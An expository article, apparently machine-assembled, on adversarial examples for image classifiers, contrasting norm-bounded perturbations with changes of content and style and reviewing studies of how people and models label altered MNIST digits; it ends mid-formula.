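# Norm-bounded perturbations versus changes of content and style in adversarial robustness

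## Norm balls, human labels, and content and style

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a machine learning model err. The best-known ones are photographs with a faint pattern of added noise that people don't notice but that makes the model name a different object, often with high confidence. Researchers in adversarial robustness build such attacks and train models to resist them. They need a rule for which changes an attacker may make, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the correct answer. The usual rule limits how far the pixel values can move. Another approach, from the theory of causation, sorts changes by whether they alter what the picture shows (its content) or only how it looks (its style). A small change is not the same as a change of style, though the two are easy to confuse.

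### Classifiers and attacks

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) follows the convention that a greyscale image of h by w pixels is a list of hw numbers between 0 and 1, and a colour image is a list of 3hw numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The network turns this list into a probability for each class, and the classifier returns the most probable class. Most experiments use one of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 numbers per image), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes, 3,072 numbers per image) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

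Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple recipe for an attack. For every pixel value, work out whether raising it would raise or lower the model's loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Then move every value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss, θ the model's parameters, x the image and y its label. With ε = 0.007 this changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a strong ImageNet classifier of the time.

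Their explanation is that many small changes to the inputs add up. If a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m, the attack moves the sum by εmn. With 3,072 inputs, weights of average size 0.01 and ε of about 0.03, the sum moves by almost 1, although no input changes by more than about 3% of its range.

### Norms and the ball

A norm reduces a list of changes to a single number that measures their size. Three norms are common. The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels changed (it is not strictly a norm, but it is usually called one). The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value.

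An ordinary digital image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change to a value is 1/255 of the range. Suppose four greyscale pixels have the values 51, 128, 230 and 102. Here are three ways to alter them.

| Change, in steps of 1/255 | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6, 0, −8, 0 | 2 | 10/255 ≈ 0.039 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |
| +8, −8, +8, −8 | 4 | 16/255 ≈ 0.063 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |
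| 0, 0, 0, −102 | 1 | 102/255 = 0.4 | 102/255 = 0.4 |

The norm ball around an image is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of it, where ε is the attacker's budget. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image at once, each by at most eight steps up or down. This admits the first two rows and excludes the third. An ℓ0 budget of one pixel does the reverse, so whether a change counts as small depends on the norm.

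The budgets have become conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust models, fixed ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Neither of the two CIFAR-10 balls contains the other. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over the ℓ2 budget, while changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. *VanillaBench* (2026), a recent comparison of robust and ordinary models, still uses 8/255 and 4/255.

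### Threat models and robust error

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a defence without one is hardly a scientific claim, because no experiment could contradict it. The norm ball supplies the "may do" part. It also gives a definite quantity to measure, the robust error of a classifier f:

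robust error = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y} ].

For each test image, the inner part equals 1 if some perturbation Δ in the ball makes the model give a label other than y, and 0 otherwise. The outer part, E, averages this value over images. Robust accuracy is one minus that average.

Nobody can check every point in a ball with thousands of dimensions, so researchers run attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly, and the attacks make it misclassify 40 of those 90. Its robust accuracy is at most 50%, and a better attack might lower that bound. In *VanillaBench*, the robust CIFAR-10 models score between 82% and 94% on clean images and between 27% and 64% under attack.

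Carlini and colleagues concede that ℓp threat models are "highly limited" and match real threats poorly, but defend them because the ball is precise and a model that fails inside it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, are more critical. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable and found no compelling case. One of their examples is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade a copyright filter. That person can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight. Gilmer and colleagues call this a content-preserving perturbation, and its pixel distance from the original can be very large.

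### The assumption about labels

The formula for robust error compares the model's answer on x + Δ with y, the label of the *unperturbed* image. This is fair only if y is correct for every image in the ball, because the maximum runs over the whole ball. Croce and colleagues say they take their budgets from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave two reasons of different strength for the choice of norm ball. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not treat two inputs differently when every value differs by less than that. This argument doesn't depend on human judgment, but it covers only changes smaller than 1/255, an eighth of the CIFAR-10 budget. On MNIST they used ε = 0.25, arguing that each pixel roughly records ink or no ink and that people read the perturbed digits without trouble.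 That observation covers only the digits people looked at, and doesn't show that they would read every other image in the same ball correctly, including one that somebody deliberately built to look like a different digit.

Adversarial training, the standard defence, relies on the same assumption, because it trains the model on attacked images with their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues described the procedure as replacing the human labeller with a heuristic that "copies labels from nearby points". If an attacked image should have a different label from the original, the model is trained on a wrong label.

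### Two kinds of adversarial example

Identifying when the assumption fails requires a source of labels other than the dataset. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduces a labelling oracle O, which assigns any input its true class, or ⊥ if it belongs to no class. For digits, the oracle's label is what people would call the image, and ⊥ covers scribbles. Let x be an image that the model f classifies correctly, so that O(x) = f(x) = y, and let x\* be a perturbed version with ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε.

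- x\* is a *sensitivity-based* adversarial example if f(x\*) ≠ f(x).
- x\* is an *invariance-based* adversarial example if f(x\*) = f(x) while O(x\*) ≠ O(x) and O(x\*) ≠ ⊥.

In the first case the model changes its answer when it should not, and in the second it fails to change its answer when it should. Tramèr and colleagues leave the oracle out of the first definition and rely on the background assumption that O(x\*) = O(x). *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, includes that condition in the definition. The stricter definition is better because, without the condition, a model that correctly changes its answer when a 3 has become a 5 would count as fooled.

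Robust error makes this mistake wherever the oracle label changes inside the ball. It counts a model that follows the change as wrong and a model that ignores it as correct. Jacobsen and colleagues describe the extreme case of a classifier that outputs the same answer for every input. No perturbation can change its output, so it has no sensitivity-based adversarial examples, but it also cannot distinguish between classes.

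The second definition also needs the bound ε. Without it, the attack is trivial, because an attacker can start from an 8 and present any unmodified image of another digit that the model misreads as an 8. The ball around x contains no invariance-based examples if ε is smaller than the distance from x to the nearest image of another class, which Tramèr and colleagues write as ε\*(x).

The condition O(x\*) ≠ ⊥ excludes a related failure, in which a model keeps its original answer on an image that people can no longer label. Such an image has not acquired a new label. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) makes large, visible changes that turn images into coloured noise without changing the model's answer. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 distance of about 16 (about 32 times the usual budget), the attacked network kept its original answer on every image, but a second network that was not used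 in the attack recognised only 48.5% of them. A pilot with five people also found a gap between human and model.

### Content, style and interventions

The causal description starts from how an image comes about. A structural causal model lists a set of variables and gives each one a rule that produces it from its direct causes plus some random noise. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, sort the causes of an image X into two groups. Content, C, holds the causes relevant to the task, and style, S, holds the rest. Both shape the image, and only content determines the label Y:

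C → X ← S, and C → Y.

For a handwritten digit, C is the digit the writer meant, and S includes the slant, the thickness of the pen and the darkness of the ink.

Zhang and colleagues assume that content C and style S are independent. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) allows content to influence style, which is often more realistic. In the paper's artificial dataset, hares tend to take on the colour of their surroundings, so the kind of animal affects its hue.

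They also define content as whatever stays fixed under a chosen set of alterations, such as crops and colour shifts. They trained networks to give matching outputs for altered copies of the same picture, then tested whether the object's class could be predicted from those outputs. The predictions were right 42% of the time with colour distortion alone, 14% with small crops alone (about chance for seven classes), and 100% with both. So a set of alterations that looks harmless may not pick out the intended content. The same worry applies to a norm ball, which is also a set of alterations chosen in advance.

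An intervention changes one rule in the model and leaves the others as they were. A hard intervention replaces the rule with a constant, such as setting every digit upright whatever the writer's habit. A soft intervention alters the rule but may keep its dependence on the variable's causes, such as making every digit lean ten degrees further than it did. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives a parallel from biology, where knocking out a gene is a hard intervention and silencing it is a soft one.

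Intervening on style (S) alone cannot change the label (Y), because the causal graph is defined with no arrow from S to Y. A norm ball does not guarantee that the label stays the same. It still appeals to researchers whose theory is about style, largely because they can compute a norm but cannot measure content (C) and style directly from a photograph. Zhang and colleagues connect the two approaches by arguing that adversarial perturbations are usually imperceptible and do not change human decisions, so it is reasonable to suppose that they come from style.

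A perturbation can be small or large, and either kind can keep or change the human label. The 3 that becomes a 5 is an example from Tramèr and colleagues. The one-pixel shift comes from Gilmer and colleagues, who point out that people would barely notice it, although it is large in any ℓp norm for most images.

| | Label kept | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Small pixel change** | A photograph of a cat with faint camera noise | A handwritten 3 turned into a 5 by changing 20 pixels |
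| **Large pixel change** | The same photograph shifted sideways by one pixel | The photograph replaced by one of a lorry |

The 3 and the 5 are close in the ℓ0 norm because they differ in only 20 of 784 pixels. In the ℓ∞ norm they may be about as far apart as two images can be, since a pixel that goes from blank to full ink changes by the full range of pixel values. The choice of norm can therefore affect which row a change belongs to, but not its column, which depends only on what people see.

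The norm ball can stand in for "changes of style only" only if the top right cell is empty at the budgets researchers use, and for changes of style in general only if the bottom left cell is empty as well.

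## Which changes a norm ball admits and which it leaves out

Whether a change of content or style fits inside a norm ball depends on how strongly it shows in the picture.

### From causes to pixels

Write the image as x = g(c, s), where the generator g is the rule that turns a content value c and a style value s into pixels. Researchers call c and s latent variables, because they shape the image without appearing in it directly. If the generator is smooth, a small change in the latents moves the pixels by roughly

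Δx ≈ J_c Δc + J_s Δs.

J_c and J_s are Jacobians, tables in which each entry gives the rate at which one pixel value changes as one latent changes. If darkening the ink by one unit raises 100 pixel values by 0.2 each, the column of J_s for ink darkness has 0.2 in those 100 places and 0 elsewhere.

The norm of J_c Δc depends on how many pixels the content affects and how strongly. Replacing the arrow from content to label with one from style to label would leave every pixel distance unchanged, so pixel distance measures how visible a latent is in the pixel values, not whether it causes the label. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, makes the related complaint that a norm gives every pixel the same weight, although people rely more on some pixels, such as those along edges.

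The approximation works only for small changes. A digit's class doesn't vary smoothly, so no small Δc turns a 3 into an 8. Changing the content from c to c′ while keeping the style s fixed moves the image by the full distance between g(c, s) and g(c′, s).

### A toy generator

The following example is invented for illustration. An image has three pixels, whose values may be any real numbers:

x = (0.4c, 3s, 0).

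The content c is −1 or +1 and is also the label. The style s can be any number between −1 and 1. Suppose also that people read the label from the sign of the first pixel, regardless of the other two. This rule gives an oracle label even to images that the generator never produces.

Switching c from +1 to −1 moves the first pixel from 0.4 to −0.4, a distance of 0.8 in the ℓ∞ norm. Moving s from one end of its range to the other changes the image by 6. If the generator were (3c, 0.4s, 0) instead, the causal graph would be the same but the two distances would be swapped, and a ball of radius 1 would contain every style but no change of label.

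Here is what two balls around the image (0.4, 0, 0) contain under the original generator.

| | Radius 0.3 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 0.1 to 0.7, so people always see +1 | −0.6 to 1.4, so people may see either label |
| Second pixel | −0.3 to 0.3, a tenth of the style range | −1 to 1, a third of the style range |
| Third pixel | −0.3 to 0.3, which no c or s produces | −1 to 1, which no c or s produces |

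The smaller ball contains only images with the original label, but it leaves out most of the style range. For example, it excludes the image (0.4, 3, 0), which has the same label but lies at distance 3. The larger ball includes the content switch and still leaves out two thirds of the styles.

The generator always sets the third pixel to 0, so moving it changes neither c nor s. The classifier sign(x₁ + 4x₃) is right on every image the generator can make, because x₃ is 0 on all of them. But if an attacker lowers the third pixel by 0.3 on an image with x₁ = 0.4, the sum becomes 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, and the classifier outputs −1 while people still see +1. The simpler classifier sign(x₁) would have resisted this attack, but no test on generated images can distinguish the two.

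At radius 1, the usual score, robust accuracy, is misleading. The classifier sign(x₁) agrees with people on every input, yet its robust accuracy is 0%, because an attacker can always push the first pixel across zero and the score counts the new answer as an error. A classifier that always answers +1 scores 50% if the classes are balanced. No classifier can score higher, since (0.4, 3s, 0) and (−0.4, 3s, 0) lie in each other's balls. A ball of this size contains changes of content, small changes of style, and changes outside the generator's range.

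### On and off the manifold

Real images have far more directions like the third pixel. Researchers call the set of images that a generator can produce the data manifold, and they assume it is a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space around it. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) used three methods to estimate the number of dimensions. Their estimates ranged from 13 to 38 for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixel values, and from 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072.

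Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether ordinary attacks stay on the manifold. They built a dataset with a known generator from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, shears, scalings and rotations. They attacked a classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, then searched for the generated image closest to each attacked one, keeping the font and letter fixed. The closest image was almost always the original, so the attacks had moved at nearly a right angle to the manifold. They found the same on handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

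They also argue that this should happen because a well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero all along the manifold near x. If the loss is flat along the manifold, its gradient has no component in those directions, so an attacker who follows the gradient leaves the manifold. In the toy example, the gradient of x₁ + 4x₃ is (1, 0, 4), which is zero for the second pixel, the only one that the generator varies continuously.

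Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe the same geometry through the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's output changes. They trained small networks on flat sheets of data inside a three-dimensional space. The boundary first moved close to the whole sheet rather than standing upright between the two classes. It then formed shallow dimples, passing below the examples of one class and above those of the other, so a short step off the sheet crosses it. The toy classifier's boundary has a similar tilt. It is only 0.08 from (0.4, 0, 0) in the ℓ∞ norm, while the boundary of sign(x₁) is 0.4 away.

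In the toy example, training leaves a large weight on a pixel that carries no information because gradient descent never changes that weight. The step for each weight is proportional to the pixel value it multiplies, and x₃ is always 0, so a weight that starts at 4 stays at 4. Haldar and colleagues argue that starting values are not the main cause in practice, since they lose their influence if training runs to convergence. In their model, each cluster of data also has a small random offset in the unused directions, and the network learns to use this offset. They prove for two-layer networks that the size of the attack needed to change the answer shrinks as the gap between pixel dimensions and data dimensions grows, and that in the ℓ∞ norm this size tends to zero. One consequence is that storing images at a higher resolution without adding detail makes a model easier to attack.

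The most recent measurements of the inputs that a network assigns to a class come from *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) adjusted many random noise images until the network gave each a probability above 0.9 of belonging to a chosen class, then measured how many dimensions the resulting images spread across. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images of a class by the same measure. The method accounts for part of that figure, because noise that moves only a short way keeps nearly all of its original spread. Even so, the figure means that almost any noise image is close to one that the network confidently classifies as, for example, a cat. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with fewer dimensions,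 but the most robust network still had about 250. The samples included recognisable animals only for a few classes of the most robust networks.

### Attacks that stay on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also ran attacks that searched over the latents instead of the pixels. They found adversarial examples harder to obtain this way, and the resulting changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Networks that made fewer ordinary test errors resisted these attacks better, but their resistance to pixel attacks was about the same. Stutz and colleagues conclude that such on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary errors found by deliberate search.

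This works only if the label stays the same, and staying on the manifold does not guarantee that. Stutz and colleagues require the original class to remain the most probable one, and enforced this by training a separate generator for each class. When they used one generator for all classes, some attacks crossed into another class even with a tighter limit on the latent perturbation. Haldar and colleagues assume that a trained model's decision boundary roughly matches the human one wherever there are data, so they treat on-manifold attacks as ones that would tend to mislead people too.

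The toy example shows how both descriptions can be right. Moving s or switching c keeps the image on the manifold, but only switching c changes the label. Moving the third pixel takes the image off the manifold and changes neither s nor c. Whether a change stays on the manifold is therefore a different question from whether it alters content or style. One could also treat the third pixel as a style variable that equals 0 throughout the data, so that every change is again one of content or style. An attack on that pixel would then give style a value of which a model that learned about style from those data would have no example.

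In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) challenged the view that networks are vulnerable mainly because adversarial examples leave the data manifold. They attacked the same networks by perturbing pixels and by perturbing a generator's latents. The table gives the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 under these attacks.

| Training | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
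|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| On pixel attacks (ℓ∞, 8/255) | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| On latent attacks | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| On both | 49.8% | 28.5% |

Training inside a norm ball gave little protection against changes made through the generator, and vice versa. But the two columns do not show which attack is stronger at equal size, because a small latent step can change the pixels a lot. Xiao and colleagues relied on a class-conditional generator to keep the label fixed.

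They ran a second comparison with equal pixel budgets. Using a first-order approximation like the one with J_c and J_s, they confined the attack to the directions in which training images of a class vary most, or to those in which they vary least. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 12% when the attack used the 500 most variable directions and to 22% when it used the 500 least variable, so high-variance directions are at least as dangerous as the others. But 500 is many times the estimated dimension of CIFAR-10, so many of those directions probably lie off the manifold as well. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) likewise separates on- and off-manifold directions by how much features vary, not by how useful they are for the task. A high-variance direction does not necessarily represent content. In the toy data, the second pixel varies most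 but has no bearing on the label.

These results fit with those of Stutz and colleagues. Attackers usually leave the manifold when they can, because that is easiest, but they can often succeed while staying on it.

### Why no single radius is enough

Tramèr and colleagues put the mismatch into general terms. They call a distance *aligned* with the labelling oracle O if, for every input x and all inputs x₁ and x₂ with O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x),

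dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

Everything with the same label as x must be closer to x than anything with a different label. Distance-oracle misalignment is any failure of this condition. The toy generator fails it because (−0.4, 0, 0) is 0.8 away from (0.4, 0, 0) and has the other label, while (0.4, 3, 0) is 3 away and has the same label. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, and so does adding random noise that leaves the bird clearly visible.

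The class-changing distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that gives x the label of another class:

ε\*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} },

where y is the label of x and ⊥ again means "no class". In the toy example it is just over 0.4, half the cost of a full content switch, because people change their answer as soon as the first pixel changes sign.

Suppose the distance is misaligned at x, so that some input x₁ with the same label as x lies further away than x₂, the nearest input with a different label. Let ε\*(x) be the distance from x to x₂. A model trained to be robust within a radius smaller than ε\*(x) may misclassify x₁, which lies outside the ball. If the radius is larger than ε\*(x), the ball contains x₂, and a model that is robust throughout the ball must wrongly give x₂ the label of x. Choosing a separate radius for each image doesn't remove the problem, because the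 argument concerns a single image.

The argument is stronger for a large radius than for a small one. With a large radius, any model that achieves the robustness it was trained for must make an error at x₂. With a small radius, a model may make an error at x₁, but it may also be correct there because the balls around other training images may cover x₁. In the toy example, balls of radius 0.3 around all generated images cover every style, and the classifier sign(x₁) is perfectly robust within them. The argument therefore shows that low robust error at any one radius cannot guarantee the absence of both kinds of error, but it does not show that every model has one of them.

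Stutz and colleagues found that earlier theoretical work by Tsipras and colleagues used too large a radius. That work argued from an artificial dataset that no model could be both accurate and robust. In the dataset, some features average η in one class and −η in the other, and the attacker may move them by 2η, the full distance between the two averages. Stutz and colleagues calculated that, in a two-feature version, such a move also changes the most probable label. The result is then no longer an adversarial example by their definition, so they consider the claimed conflict between accuracy and robustness questionable.

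### An aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier

A better distance could replace the pixel norm, but Lemma 4 in the paper by Tramèr and colleagues shows that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

The proof uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the closest stored example. Suppose somebody has an aligned distance for handwritten digits and stores one labelled example of each digit. Alignment guarantees that any new digit is closer to the stored example of its own class than to the other nine, so the classifier is always right with only ten labelled images.

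Conversely, a perfect classifier f defines an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs if f gives them the same label and 1 if it does not. This distance is useless for building the classifier, because anyone who could compute it would already have solved the task.

The lemma concerns perfect alignment over all inputs, which is a very strict requirement. Measured from any given 3, even the least similar 3 that anyone could write must be closer than the most similar 8. The lemma does not rule out a distance that is correct on most comparisons, which would still be useful. By the same nearest-neighbour construction, such a distance would give a classifier that is right on most images, and classifiers of that quality already exist. If a threat model only needs to avoid wrong labels, the distance does not have to be aligned. It is enough to keep the radius below ε\*(x), which is possible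 even with a crude pixel norm, although the ball then leaves out many harmless changes of style.

### A limit that applies to every labelling

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a result that holds for any way of sorting images into classes, including the way people do it. They consider all possible images of n by n pixels with h colour channels, and call a class "interesting" if it is not empty and holds at most half of them. At most one class can fail this test. Their theorem states that, for any c > 0 (here just a number, not content), the share of an interesting class that withstands every ℓp perturbation of size

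(2 + c√h · n)^(1/max(p, 1))

is less than 2e^(−2c²). So for all classes but one, a perturbation of order n^(1/max(p,1)) is enough to change the label of most images.

The proof treats each possible image as a point and links two points if they differ in one value. In this network, any set that fills no more than half the space grows quickly when everything within about n steps of it is added. If many images in a class were more than n steps from its edge, everything within n steps of them would also belong to the class, but those images would outnumber the class itself. The bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor as n grows and the number of grey levels stays fixed. A classifier that labels images by whether their pixel values add up to more than the midpoint has classes that are robust at nearly this scale.

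To show what "small" means, the table gives the sizes of change, calculated from the formulas, that are enough to relabel 99% of any interesting class. The ℓ2 column uses a second bound from the same paper, which is tighter for 8-bit images. The diameter is the greatest ℓ2 distance between any two images of that size.

| Image size | Values to change | Share of all values | ℓ2 size of change | ℓ2 diameter |
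|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey (MNIST) | 48 | 6% | 3.5 | 28 |
| 32 × 32, colour (CIFAR-10) | 92 | 3% | 3.7 | 55 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 634 | 0.4% | 6.3 | 388 |

The change shrinks towards zero relative to the diameter as images grow. It is still large, since 3.7 is more than seven times the ℓ2 budget usually used in robustness research on CIFAR-10. The theorem gives no useful limit for the ℓ∞ norm, because the bound approaches 1, the whole range of a pixel value, as p grows.

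To apply the theorem to people, Dai and Gifford imagine someone in a room who either labels each image that appears on a screen or leaves it unlabelled. Most possible images look like static, so the labelled ones form an interesting class, and a small perturbation can turn most of them into images without a label. They connect this with line drawings, where changing a few pixels can add a parachute to a scene. But an image that people can no longer name has lost its label without gaining another, so it falls under ⊥, which the definitions of ε\*(x) and of invariance-based adversarial examples both exclude.

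In the theorem, "most" refers to all possible images, not just natural ones. Every clean photograph of a cat has a vast number of noisy versions in which the cat is barely visible. Those versions could make up nearly all of the class, and the photographs people actually take could all fall in the 1% that the theorem does not cover. Dai and Gifford contrast their result with an earlier bound by Fawzi and colleagues, which applies to images from a generator but depends on that generator's properties. For real digits and photographs, finding ε\*(x) requires altering images and asking people what they see.

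## Small changes that turn one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST to estimate ε\*(x) for real images because it was the only vision dataset on which researchers had trained models that stay robust in balls of non-negligible size. They concede that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, a method for training networks whose robustness can be proved for individual images. The proof succeeds for about 93% of MNIST test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, but only about 33% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius roughly a tenth as large (8/255).

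Part of the reason is that MNIST pixels are nearly all either blank (0) or full ink (1). Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found that adversarial training did not do much better in the ℓ∞ norm than a network that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying. If an attacker raises a blank pixel to 0.3, it still rounds to 0, so the perturbation disappears. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that rounding also deletes changes that matter. They show a 1 and a 4 that people easily tell apart but that round to the same image, so a network that receives the rounded image must give both the same label.

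### How the attack builds a new digit

The attack looks for the smallest change to an image x that makes people see a different digit. No program can compute what people would see, so Tramèr and colleagues used shapes from training images with known labels. The procedure for the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, has five steps.

1. Take the training images whose label differs from that of x, leaving out the 20% that are least typical of their class.
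2. Make copies of them with small rotations (up to 20 degrees), shifts (up to 6 pixels), shears (up to 20%) and changes of size (up to 50%). Such changes should not alter which digit people see.
3. Choose the copy that differs from x in the fewest pixels.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
5. Apply every possible combination of clusters to x, and use a generative network to score how plausible each result is as an example of the new class.

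In the paper's worked example, x is an 8 and the nearest aligned image is a 3. The differences between the two images form three clusters, which give eight combinations. Changing just one cluster is enough to turn the 8 into a 3. Another combination also produces a 3 but adds unnecessary pixels at the bottom, and a third does not change the digit. Choosing among the combinations halves the number of changed pixels on average.

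The successful ℓ0 examples change 25.9 pixels on average, about 3% of the image. That is roughly half the 48 values in Dai and Gifford's bound, which also counts changes that leave an image with no label.

The ℓ∞ version is simpler because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing fewer pixels has no advantage. Tramèr and colleagues chose target classes that tended to give convincing results (a 1 always became a 7 or a 4). They then moved each pixel of x as far towards the target image as the limit of 0.3 or 0.4 allowed.

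They also made examples by hand, using an image editor they built that enforces the norm limit while someone paints. One of the five researchers used it to alter 50 random test images until each seemed to show a different digit.

The attack does not use a classifier, so the researchers could collect expensive human labels once and test every model on the same images. If people see a new digit after a change of size d, the class-changing distance ε\*(x) is at most d, regardless of the model. If they still see the old digit, ε\*(x) may be larger than d, or the attack may have missed a change of the same size that would have made them see a new one.

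### What people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified test images and half chosen at random from the altered ones. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. Tramèr and colleagues count an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the altered image gave it the same label and that label differed from the original.

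| Change | Label changed, automated attack | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | |
| ℓ0 | 55% | |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Two of these figures, 55% for the ℓ0 examples and 21% for the ℓ∞ examples at 0.3, probably count every image for which the most common answer was a new digit, even if that answer fell short of the 70% threshold. The paper says that of the 100 ℓ0 examples, 55 changed label, 34 kept it and 18 produced no consensus, which adds up to 107. The earlier account by Jacobsen and colleagues gives 48, 34 and 18, which adds up to 100, and reports that 14 of the ℓ∞ examples met the threshold, although its table also lists success rates of 55% and 21%. Under the 70% threshold, the rates would be 48% and 14%.

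Each image also received fewer than six votes on average, because 40 people judged 50 altered digits each and their 2,000 judgements were spread over at least 350 images. One vote could therefore change whether an image passed the threshold.

The large difference between the automated and hand-made examples at 0.4 shows how much the automated attack misses. Raising the radius from 0.3 to 0.4 also matters a great deal on this dataset. At 0.3 an attacker can raise a blank pixel to 0.3 and fade an inked one to 0.7, a difference of 0.4. At 0.4 the values are 0.4 and 0.6, so new strokes are nearly as strong as the original ones. At 0.5 the attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey. Jacobsen and colleagues add that some pairs of digits are easier to convert into each other than others, which makes it hard to choose one radius for the whole dataset.

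As in the toy example, a model that always agrees with people loses robust accuracy on every digit that someone can turn into another within the budget. If the 50 hand-altered digits are typical, its robust accuracy could be at most about 12% at radius 0.4 and about 74% at radius 0.3, though these limits are rough because they come from so few images. At 0.3, Schott and colleagues cite 88.79% for the best-known adversarially trained network, and CROWN-IBP gives a proven 93%. Scores so far above 74% suggest that the models keep the original label on digits that people now read differently.

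### How the models answered

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on an ordinary network and five defended ones. The table shows how often each model gave the new label on automated examples whose human label had changed. All six models were right on 99% of unmodified digits.

| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended (ResNet-18) | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 38% | 19%\* | 27%\* |
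| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 56%\* | 0% | 16%\* |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 27%\* | 5%\* | 19%\* |

ℓ0 Sparse, by Bafna and colleagues, is a defence against changes to a few pixels. The two adversarially trained networks come from Madry and colleagues, whose version of adversarial training became the standard one. ABS and Binary-ABS are the models of Schott and colleagues.

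An asterisk means that the altered images lie outside the defence's threat model. For example, Madry and colleagues trained their ℓ∞ network for a radius of 0.3 and made no claim about changes of 0.4, or about images in which a few pixels go from blank to full ink. If the network mislabels such an image, the mistake is not one its designers asked for. In the entries without an asterisk, the altered image lies within the range of changes the defence is meant to withstand, so a model that keeps its original answer does what its designers wanted and is wrong. Every defended model does worse than the undefended network on these entries.

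The undefended network's labels match people's more often at 0.4 than at 0.3, even though a larger budget should help the attacker. Among images whose human label has changed, those with larger perturbations are more likely to change the model's answer too.

ABS is of particular interest because Schott and colleagues wanted it to learn "a causal model of the inputs". It has a separate generative model for each digit. To classify an image, it searches each generator's latent variables for the best reconstruction and picks the class that explains the image best. Up to constants, the score for class c is

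−‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − (a penalty for unusual latents z),

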